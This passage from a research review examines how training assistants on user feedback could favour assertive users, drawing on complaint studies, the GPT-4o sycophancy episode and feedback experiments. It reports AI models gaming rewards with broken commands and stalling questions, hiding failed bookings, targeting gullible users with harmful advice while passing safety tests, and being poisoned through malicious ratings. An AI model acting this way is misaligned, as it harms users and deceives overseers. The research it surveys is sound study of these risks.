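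Users of an assistant might also learn from success that pushing back works. But while neighbours in Buenos Aires could see a repaired sidewalk, users normally can't see an assistant give way to someone else. Any such learning would probably be confined to people who had already pushed back, which could widen the gap between assertive and quiet users.

### Disputing a decision

A decision about someone's welfare benefits or exam grade mainly affects that person, while a broken sidewalk affects everyone who walks past. People often have to challenge decisions about their own benefits or grades alone, much as a user has to challenge an assistant.

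Gilad and Assouline (2024), in *Citizens’ choice to voice in response to administrative burdens*, examined which welfare applicants were inclined to criticise the obstacles they met when applying. Applicants from minorities and those who had relied on means-tested benefits before were less inclined to do so, while those with an academic education were more inclined. Gilad and Assouline suggest that applicants' self-confidence and their sense of their standing with officials explain the pattern. Differences in knowledge and skills didn't explain it. A welfare office that acts on the criticism it receives will therefore tend to fix the problems of people who had an easier time.

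People may not complain even when they know how to and believe they are right. The Fahs-Beck Fund's *Administrative Justice in Public Welfare Bureaucracies* (2021) describes interviews with 28 welfare recipients whom officials had penalised for breaking work rules. Nearly all believed the penalty was wrong and knew they could appeal, yet recipients in general rarely use appeal hearings. Sharan and Kumar's *Something to Complain About*, however, presents evidence that historically marginalised groups in the Indian state of Bihar use a formal complaint system to press their claims.

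Disputed university grades are the closest parallel to pushback, because the student objects to a judgement that someone has already made. At a large American public university, Li and Zafar (2023), in *Ask and You Shall Receive?*, found that male students were 18.6% more likely than female students to have an instructor change a grade in their favour. If all such changes follow requests, this advantage breaks down as

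1.186 = (men's request rate ÷ women's) × (men's success rate ÷ women's).

Records of changed grades can't show whether men make 18.6% more requests than women and succeed equally often or, for example, make 10% more requests and succeed about 8% more often. Li and Zafar surveyed students and instructors and found that men asked more often. They also ran an experiment with real incentives, in which men were willing to pay more for the chance to request a regrade. Willingness to pay measures how inclined students are to ask, separately from how instructors treat their requests. Men's greater tendency to ask probably explains at least part of the gap, but these results don't establish that instructors treat men's and women's requests alike.

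### Measuring need, reporting and response in assistants

For assistants, need is how often each group of users gets a bad answer, whether or not anyone objects. Measuring it requires an equivalent of Boston's sidewalk survey. Assessors would check a random sample of answers without knowing how the users reacted. If they checked only disputed answers, they would miss the bad answers that users didn't object to.

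The reporting rate is the share of bad answers that users dispute. Users also dispute good answers, as the commuter did in the tax example, so the share of those needs to be measured too. Huang's comparison of pushback against correct and incorrect challenges comes close to providing both figures, but doesn't divide users into groups. The duplicate method is hard to apply to assistants because it requires several people to encounter the same problem independently, and an assistant's mistake usually appears in one person's conversation. Liu and colleagues note that the method doesn't easily handle private problems such as bedbugs in an apartment.

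Response is what the assistant does after an objection. Researchers have to vary who objects or how, while holding the original answer and the merit of the objection constant, to find out whether the assistant favours some users. They need something like Calgary's coin flip to find out whether objecting helps at all. This is easier with an assistant than with a city, since a researcher can copy a conversation, add an objection to one copy and compare what the assistant does next.

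## Whose feedback reaches the training data

Training on user feedback can draw only on the feedback users give, and most give little. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google provides to its own programmers, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for every answer. They sampled 372 programmers who used it more than occasionally. In nine weeks, these users sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%.

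Visitors to a public demonstration of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 gave feedback more often. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that visitors liked 4% of the largest version's messages and disliked 3%. Crowdworkers who reviewed rated messages from a smaller version agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

The few ratings that users leave are not typical of their experience. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) explain in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that people tend to rate an answer when it delights them or, far more often, when something has gone wrong. They cite a deployed system where 34% of answers were good judging by its ratings, but the corrected estimate was 83%.

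### Finding feedback in the next message

Developers who want more feedback can look for it in users' follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues used a language model to rate each one on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. At first it misclassified pasted error messages as annoyance, so they had a model extract the programmer's own words and rescored those. About 7% of all messages were rated negative and 1% positive, together providing more than thirteen times as many signals as the feedback buttons. Human reviewers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 75% of them.

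*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) turned such messages into training data for a reward model. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a language model classified 82% as having no clear feedback, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. For the full dataset, it sorted follow-ups into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, with unclear cases assigned to the neutral middle level. Peng and colleagues kept some neutral cases that seemed to belong to satisfied exchanges and discarded the other neutral cases. That left about 186,000 replies, each with a score from 1 to 4.

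How common feedback appears to be depends heavily on how it is defined. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations and counted 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback, along with 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Their definition includes rewording a request or asking for a missing detail, which many users would not consider complaining. Across WildChat and a second collection, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. A blunt "that's wrong" is presumably easier to detect than a hint, which would give assertive users a further advantage.

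Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of complaints makes good training material. They had a stronger model write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes only the original request. They then trained smaller models on these answers. With WildChat data, the smaller model Vicuna-7B improved from 6.09 to 6.86 on a test of short questions when the stronger model was shown the complaints, and to 6.38 when it was not. On a test of longer, harder requests, Vicuna-7B fell from 26.0 to 23.4 with the complaints and rose to 28.0 without them, possibly because learning to guess at unspoken wishes made it follow clear instructions less closely.

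Praise was also unreliable. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

### Silent users and polite ones

A user who gets a bad answer and leaves contributes nothing to these methods. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who train a model directly on users' next messages, began with about 20,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. About 6,000 of these contained only one request and one reply, so there was no next message to train on. Users who reply by changing the subject also have little influence, because their messages produce almost no training signal.

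The selected conversations were about 3% of the original collection. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were smaller and the score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. This gives developers a practical reason to prefer conversations in which users complain.

Some dissatisfied users stop using the assistant. Nam and colleagues found that programmers whose messages had been more negative in the first four weeks were less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was weak (0.15) and doesn't establish that bad answers made them leave, but those who left for any reason could no longer send feedback.

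A different problem is that a system can mistake politeness for approval. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the day's attempts that a separate model judged to have pleased simulated users, based on their reactions. An early version of this judge classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The next version still counted polite farewells as successes, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed after training on such failures the first night.

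Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict. It did better when users could see the result. In a customer-service test where they could not, it classified the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it chose for training were failures that customers had thanked the assistant for. So the training data may record a polite user's bad experience as a good one, while an assertive user's complaint is at least recorded as negative.

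### What makes people push back

Huang's study of how WildChat users react to being challenged or endorsed suggests that people don't complain mainly about mistakes, which would make their complaints a less useful guide. For each of the study's 1,777 conversations, a language model wrote what the user might have said next. A judging model labelled the real and simulated replies without being told which were real, and a model rated whether the assistant's position was correct. The table gives the share of replies that pushed back.

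| What the assistant did | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's view, correctly | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's view, incorrectly | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users pushed back more often by about 12 percentage points when the assistant challenged them, whether or not it was right, and by about 5 points when it made an error. Simulated users reacted mostly to errors. They often disputed the belief they were supposed to hold, apparently because it was false and the model generating their messages had the correct information.

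A system that treats pushback as a sign of error would therefore learn from real users that some correct challenges were mistakes. The figures imply that the assistant was right in about 73% of all its challenges and about 69% of those that users disputed. A system that recorded every disputed challenge as a mistake would thus be wrong about seven times in ten, or about six times in ten if the second judge's wider split is applied to the same mix of challenges.

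Users also pushed back more often when the assistant correctly challenged them (19.3%) than when it endorsed a false belief (12.2%). Training that penalises responses that draw pushback would therefore favour agreeing with a false belief over correcting it. This is the problem Prendergast describes, in which clients have no reason to report an error in their favour.

These figures are observational, and Huang decided to compare correct and incorrect positions only after collecting the data. The study also focused on unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8–10% of users pushed back.

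Simulated users also vary by model. The figures in the table come from one GPT model. Users simulated by two Claude models reacted to disagreement about as much as real people did, but pushed back far more often overall. If simulated users complain mainly about errors, a training method that treats complaints as reliable will look safer in tests with them than it would be with real people.

### How a vocal group gains weight

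How much influence a group has on the training data depends on its size and how often its members give feedback. If group A makes up a share n_A of users and gives feedback at rate f_A per user, its weight is

w_A = n_A·f_A ÷ (sum of n·f over all groups).

If 10% of users give feedback at ten times the rate of everyone else, they supply (0.1 × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1), or 53%, of all feedback. A person's feedback rate depends on how much they use the assistant and how often they comment when they do. For example, people who use it five times as much as others and comment in twice as large a share of their conversations give feedback at ten times the others' rate.

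This can turn a minority view into an apparent majority. Suppose 80% of the vocal tenth and 30% of everyone else prefer an assistant that gives way when challenged. Then 35% of all users prefer it, but 56% of the feedback favours it.

Nobody appears to have published the figures needed to apply this formula to assertive and quiet users of an assistant, or comparisons of feedback rates by age, sex, education or expertise. The differences in who complains to public services make similar differences plausible here, but typing an objection takes much less effort than filing a complaint with a city. Some behaviour persists from one message to the next. Shuster and colleagues found that people who sent BlenderBot one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more, though this is evidence about hostile users rather than people who dispute answers.

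A group's weight is also only a rough guide to its influence on the finished model, because a few complaints can have a large effect if little else in the data bears on the same question. Peng and colleagues identified 572 complaints about justified refusals, about 0.3% of their final dataset. When they left these uncorrected, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a justified refusal in 28.5% of test cases, down from 90.4%.

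Reward models seem to improve when their training data comes from more people. Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and found that the one drawn from ten times as many users consistently produced a better reward model. Limiting the number of examples from each person could therefore improve a model as well as reduce the influence of its most vocal users.

### Active users of recommender systems

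Recommender systems, which suggest products, films or places, raised a similar concern earlier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, compared the most active 5% of users in Amazon data with everyone else. Four recommendation methods all served active users better in each of three product categories. For groceries, one method's F1 score was 36.0% for active users and 12.5% for the rest. F1 combines the share of ten suggestions that were right with the share of the user's purchases that they included.

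Part of that gap comes from the F1 measure. If a user has only one purchase left to predict, ten suggestions can score at most 18%. On another measure, which adjusts for this limit, the scores were 68% and 36%. But a high score on that measure is still easier to get when a user has more purchases to find.

Li and colleagues narrowed the gap by reordering each user's suggestions under a limit on how far the two groups' scores could differ. The F1 scores for groceries became 20.8% and 15.0%, and the average over all users rose slightly because there were so many less active users. Rahmani, Dehghan and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, point out that such methods require information about which suggestions are right, which a working system doesn't have. They tried the approach without that information on eight datasets and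 found that its success depended heavily on the type of product and on how they defined the advantaged group.

Active users don't always get better recommendations. *MCLMR* (2026) reports better results for less active users on three Chinese shopping datasets, measured by how many relevant items appeared among 50 suggestions. But *Do We Really Need SFT?* (2025), which studies recommendations of places to visit, describes inactive users as the difficult cases. Those in its New York data had an average of 1.9 recorded trips to learn from.

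The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) cautions that such gaps may not be enough to show unfairness, since a system naturally does better with more information about someone. But it adds that some groups may have had fewer opportunities to use a system.

The comparison with assistants is limited, because an active shopper benefits mainly from what the system knows about that shopper. When an assistant uses the same model for everyone, one user's corrections change later answers for all users. Personalised assistants are a closer match. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and uses one person's past corrections to adjust its answers to that person. It assumes that users make corrections to get a response they expect to like better, and that on average they succeed.

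Kleine Buening and colleagues tested personalisation by training a model on the replies of a simulated user with particular tastes in writing. After 50 exchanges, a judging model preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. This kind of personalisation offers little to users who never comment on an answer, but it keeps an assertive user's bad corrections from affecting other users, provided developers don't also train the shared model on those corrections.

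### Correcting the weights

The standard remedy for unequal feedback rates is to divide each message's weight by the rate for the group it came from. A group's total weight then becomes n·f·(1/f), which is n, its share of users. With 1,000 users in the earlier example, the vocal 100 send 1,000 messages and the other 900 send 900. If each message from the larger group counts ten times as much as one from the vocal group, the feedback again shows 35% of users preferring an assistant that gives way. The drawback is that a careless or malicious message from the larger group also counts ten times as much.

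Weighting can't recover the views of users who never give feedback. If half of the 900 send nothing and the other half send two messages each, the group's rate is still one message per user, so the calculation doesn't change. The users who gave feedback then stand in for those who didn't. That works only if the two halves want similar things and get answers of similar quality, and the feedback alone can't show whether they do.

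Morandi and Viswanathan show that weighting feedback to correct for who responds can fail badly when dissatisfied users respond more often. They took about 10,000 answers with known quality scores, of which 62.5% were good, and simulated users who rated only some of them. When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, weighting by the inverse of each topic's feedback rate brought the estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true figure. When dissatisfied users could be up to ten times as likely as satisfied ones to respond, the estimate was 26% from the raw ratings and only 38% after weighting.

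Suppose 80% of answers on a topic are good, and 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. Out of 1,000 answers, 16 get positive ratings and 20 get negative ones, so only 44% of the ratings are positive. Giving the topic more weight multiplies both numbers equally and leaves the 44% unchanged.

Morandi and Viswanathan got a closer estimate of 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%, by adding rough assumptions about how much more often dissatisfied users respond. The correction depends on those assumptions being roughly right. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points, while the raw ratings were off by 2.5.

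Correcting for assertiveness would be harder still, because a developer can usually tell what a conversation is about but often has no sign of how assertive a user is except the feedback itself. A user who has never complained may be reluctant to complain, or may have had good answers.

Another approach is to treat a user's silence as feedback. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained a model to predict which BlenderBot messages would get a reply, on the theory that people abandon bad conversations. They then used the model to choose among possible responses. The share of controversial responses rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, possibly because people are more likely to reply when provoked.

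The random checks by assessors suggested earlier for measuring need would also give quiet users weight without requiring them to speak up. Assessors can often tell whether an answer was correct, but less easily whether it was what the user wanted.

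## What training on user ratings does to a model

Training on user ratings could make later versions of a model more agreeable towards everyone, or only towards the people whose ratings reward agreement. The best-known case, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o (then ChatGPT's default model), affected everyone.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's models learn from several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. According to OpenAI, the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

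The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had done well in the company's pre-launch tests, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway, largely because users in a small trial had liked it. Such trials rely partly on ratings, which had also influenced the training, so a model that had learned to please raters was likely to pass.

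OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also states that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, with a single default personality. So a change in that personality also reached people who had never rated anything.

Neither account compares users who rated often with those who didn't, so the episode is not evidence that assertive users got special treatment. It also doesn't show how much of the shift came from ratings, because the company changed several things at once. The company says only that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift.

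Afterwards the company added tests for sycophancy and said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch. It also planned an early trial for people who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers are probably more vocal than most users, so the trial could catch problems sooner but also give vocal users more influence.

### Products that learn from live feedback

A trial at Meta isolates the effect of feedback better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on a third reward for replies likely to get a heart reaction from users. They then randomly assigned real users to the versions, with at least a million messages for each.

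| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts started saying goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it sent one farewell after another. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

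Hearts were so rare that the 28% increase came to about 0.3 extra hearts per thousand replies. There were about 21 extra goodbyes per thousand, so nearly all of them got no heart. A small minority's reactions had changed how the chatbot spoke to everyone. But a heart is praise, so this trial can't show what a model would learn from complaints.

A later project at Meta avoided using such reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the company's social chatbots, eight of which Meta released on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictions favoured flattery. People also seldom rated clarifying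 questions, waiting instead for the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions.

The predictions also depended too much on the user's mood in earlier messages and too little on the latest reply. If an irritated user's mood lowered the predicted rating of every reply equally, it wouldn't affect which reply training favoured. But this dependence on mood does suggest that a model trained on reactions can detect irritation, and it might then learn which replies users prefer when they are irritated. Nie and colleagues used trained annotators' judgements as their main reward, and used the predictions only to help choose examples for an earlier stage of training.

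Live feedback seems to have modestly improved the assistant at the coding company Cursor. Jackson and colleagues report that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% in a trial with users, and that the assistant's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in people's code.

The assistant also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. On tasks where it was likely to fail, it issued commands that didn't work, because the system left those cases out of training. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. Giving in to people who complain could also reduce the number of dissatisfied messages, and no one could tell from that number alone why it had fallen.

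Some feedback doesn't depend on users' willingness to complain. Cursor also trains its autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, on how people respond to live suggestions. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while the number of unwanted ones fell. Everyone who sees a suggestion either accepts it or doesn't, so quiet users contribute as much feedback as vocal ones who do the same amount of work.

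### How ratings could favour assertive users

No published account shows any of these products treating assertive users differently, but an example with invented numbers shows how ratings could cause this. Suppose users sometimes dispute a correct answer, and the model can hold firm or concede. Holding firm earns a reward of 0.10 for accuracy. Assertive users' ratings subtract 0.15 if the model holds firm and add 0.08 if it concedes. Quiet users also dispute answers occasionally, but never rate them.

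| | Reward for holding firm | Reward for conceding |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive user | 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Quiet user | 0.10 | 0 |

A model that can tell assertive users from quiet ones gets the best ratings by conceding to the assertive users and holding firm with the quiet ones. This is true no matter how few users are assertive, because conceding to them doesn't lower the model's ratings from anyone else.

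A model that can't tell them apart has to treat everyone alike. If assertive users account for a share s of the disputes, the average reward is 0.10 − 0.15s for holding firm and 0.08s for conceding. Conceding does better when

s > 0.10 ÷ (0.15 + 0.08) ≈ 43%.

Below that level, the model holds firm with everyone, and the assertive users' ratings have no effect. Above it, the model concedes to everyone, and quiet users who were wrong get bad answers because of other people's ratings.

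Assertive users each start more disputes, so they can account for 43% of disputes while making up a smaller share of users. If they push back in 40% of conversations and quiet users in 10%, as in the earlier refund example, they need to be only about 16% of users.

The threshold also depends on the size of the accuracy reward. Halving that reward to 0.05 lowers the threshold from 43% to 22%. When it is above 0.23, conceding to a mistaken objection never increases the model's reward, whoever makes the objection. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that a weaker main reward signal in the GPT-4o update allowed a general shift towards agreement.

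In practice a model would usually have imperfect clues about which users are assertive. Suppose assertive users account for 20% of disputes, and that 60% of their disputes begin with a curt message, compared with 10% of quiet users' disputes. Assertive users then account for 60% of the disputes that begin curtly (0.12 out of 0.20). This is above 43%, so the model does best by conceding whenever the opening is curt. It would then concede in 60% of assertive users' disputes and 10% of quiet users', missing the assertive users who opened politely and conceding to the quiet users who happened to open curtly.

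An assistant could also get clues from repeated objections or from its stored memories of earlier conversations. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

The example assumes that training finds the behaviour with the highest reward. In practice, training changes a model's existing behaviour in small steps, and developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. The model may therefore never learn the selective behaviour, even when that would score best.

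### A model that learned whom to exploit

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on ratings can make a model behave differently with different users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations good and the worst-rated sixteenth bad. They trained the model on both groups, then repeated the process with the resulting model.

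Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it doesn't need two replies to the same message. For each labelled reply, it calculates

r = log [ probability under the model in training ÷ probability under a reference copy ].

Training pushes r up for good replies and down for bad ones, with less force once r is far from a reference level.

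The researchers created four situations in which ratings rewarded bad behaviour.

| Situation | What ratings rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations about temptations such as gambling or theft | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Bookings made through a tool that always failed, out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
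| Advice on whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Getting the user to go ahead, which led to a good experience and higher ratings | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

At first, every simulated user rated this way, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by mixing two types of user. A model could win good ratings from "gameable" users through harmful replies, while the other users rewarded sound advice. A profile attached to each conversation described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

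Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while advising everyone else properly. As in the two-user example, being few did not protect these users, because the model could recognise them.

Further tests, in which half the users were gameable, showed that the model could learn to target them even if their profiles didn't mention gullibility. When the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than before. In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out a user's type from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Williams and colleagues expected these rates to vary with the proportion of gameable users, for the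 same reason that the two-user example has a threshold.

The study shows that a model can learn to treat users differently, but not that it favours assertive ones. The model learned to give each group what that group rated well. It harmed the gameable users, who were trusting and dependent, by agreeing with them, and gave better advice to the independent users, who may have more in common with assertive people. The test with colours suggests that a model could also learn to respond to signs of assertiveness if assertive users rated answers differently, but nobody appears to have tested this.

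The results also depend on simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated people were more sycophantic than the models. A model trained on simulated ratings could therefore learn the wrong things about people. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up were unrealistic, such as the tool that always failed, but argue that selective harm requires only a small minority of real users to rate as the simulated users did.

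Training also increased harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small and old by current standards. There seems to be no independent replication.

Some newer models can treat vulnerable people differently without training on ratings. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested assistants instructed to pursue a business's goal with customers. Nine open models exploited customers who mentioned financial strain 10.4 percentage points more often than matched customers who didn't, and those who mentioned distress 6.7 points more often. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pursued the goal. The selective treatment followed from instructions, and the targets were again vulnerable people rather than assertive ones.

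### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. Those trained with only 2% gameable users scored no differently from it. The harmful behaviour depended on cues about the user that general-purpose tests don't contain. By the same logic, a model that conceded only to people who seemed assertive could pass a sycophancy test written in a neutral tone.

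Mixing safety examples into the training didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on standard tests, so a developer relying on them might have thought the problem was solved.

Filtering worked somewhat better. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried different instructions and a five-point scale of harm, and one version used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

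In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all. In one case it questioned whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The checking model missed much of this steering, even though it was shown the failed booking and told to treat hidden errors as deception.

In therapy and political conversations, the checking model removed most of the overtly harmful examples, but the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Similarly, if developers filtered out every blatant case of an assistant abandoning a correct answer, the trained model might still learn from milder cases, such as needless hedging after an objection.

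The model's written reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It had learned this even though its training didn't include written reasoning.

The researchers point out that paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about who will judge its reply. A user's rating comes from the person who wrote the messages the model is answering. Annotators can still reward agreeable answers, but a model can't easily learn to tailor its answers to individual annotators.

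### When a reward for some changes answers for all

Selective behaviour can also spread to other users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one example to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. The reward happened to give higher scores to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

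The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Some of the model's writing that mentioned goblins also got into the training data for later stages, which could reinforce the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and still had the habit.

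Although this reward was for style and didn't come from user ratings, the result shows that a behaviour can become more common everywhere while staying concentrated in one setting. Similarly, a model that learned to concede to assertive users could become somewhat more likely to concede to quiet ones. It might still concede more often to assertive users while giving mistaken quiet users worse answers than before.

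Repeated feedback from one person can also change what a model tells everyone. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who got a small open model to produce both true and false statements, then upvoted the false ones. They trained the model on a mix of these ratings and ordinary feedback. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were malicious, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal on up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

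Mixing in ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. For false financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest this happened because the malicious examples all pushed in the same direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concerned other subjects and so didn't cancel them out. This supports the earlier point that a group's share of the feedback is only a rough guide to its influence.

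The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. At the usual amounts of malicious feedback, false facts didn't carry over into open-ended replies. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, false facts appeared in only 16% of replies. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after 200 malicious examples. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new fact. If they are right, giving way to objections should be fairly easy to reinforce, since assistants already do it.

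Training with a different method produced smaller effects, and no one seems to have independently replicated this study either. The researchers couldn't test the safeguards that commercial developers use. Their simulated user chose prompts to have the greatest effect, whereas an ordinary assertive user rates whatever comes up. Many such users would have to favour the same behaviour in their ratings to have a similar effect, as they might if they all marked an assistant down for disagreeing with them.

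## Whether models agree more with users who signal they will not be moved

A user can discourage disagreement before the assistant replies. Suppose the commuter in the tax example had begun with "I know I can deduct my commute, so just tell me which form to use." This message shows that a correction would be unwelcome, even though it doesn't dispute anything. Any extra agreement that such messages produce is the direct term in the formula for gaps between users.

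### Whether people reward agreement

Models could pick up this habit in training if people prefer replies that agree with them. The best-known evidence that people do comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that five assistants of the time gave in easily, even to hesitant users. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27 percentage points.

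To find out whether human preferences encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a collection of choices that crowdworkers made for Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and matching the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then estimated how much each feature mattered, using

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(α_1·φ_1 + α_2·φ_2 + … + α_23·φ_23).

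φ is 1 if response A shows more of the feature, −1 if response B does and 0 if they are equal. The weight α measures the feature's importance, and σ converts the total into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which response won. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped a response win.

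"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which had been trained partly on people's choices between replies. It preferred a persuasive reply endorsing a user's misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred the correction, so some of its apparent preference for agreement was a preference for fuller answers. For the hardest misconceptions, however, it still chose the false reply over the explained correction 45% of the time.

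Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every model deferred to claims in the prompt even before its developers began training it to be an assistant, so human preferences may strengthen this tendency but don't create it.

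### Agreement that users deserved

Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated deserved agreement from undeserved agreement, in three datasets of human choices. The first was again HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers judged replies as if they had written the requests themselves. The second was Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' replies to their own messages. The third was Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to capture a wide range of values.

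A language model graded how much each reply agreed with the user, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column gives the same gap for inappropriate agreement only.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
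|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

People preferred agreement, but much of that agreement was warranted. In Chatbot Arena, preferred replies were 14.2 points more agreeable when users made valid factual claims. Preferred replies there were also 4.1 points less likely to challenge a user without good reason, a larger difference than the 2.0 points for inappropriate agreement. One exception was unsound moral claims, for which preferred replies were 23.4 points more agreeable.

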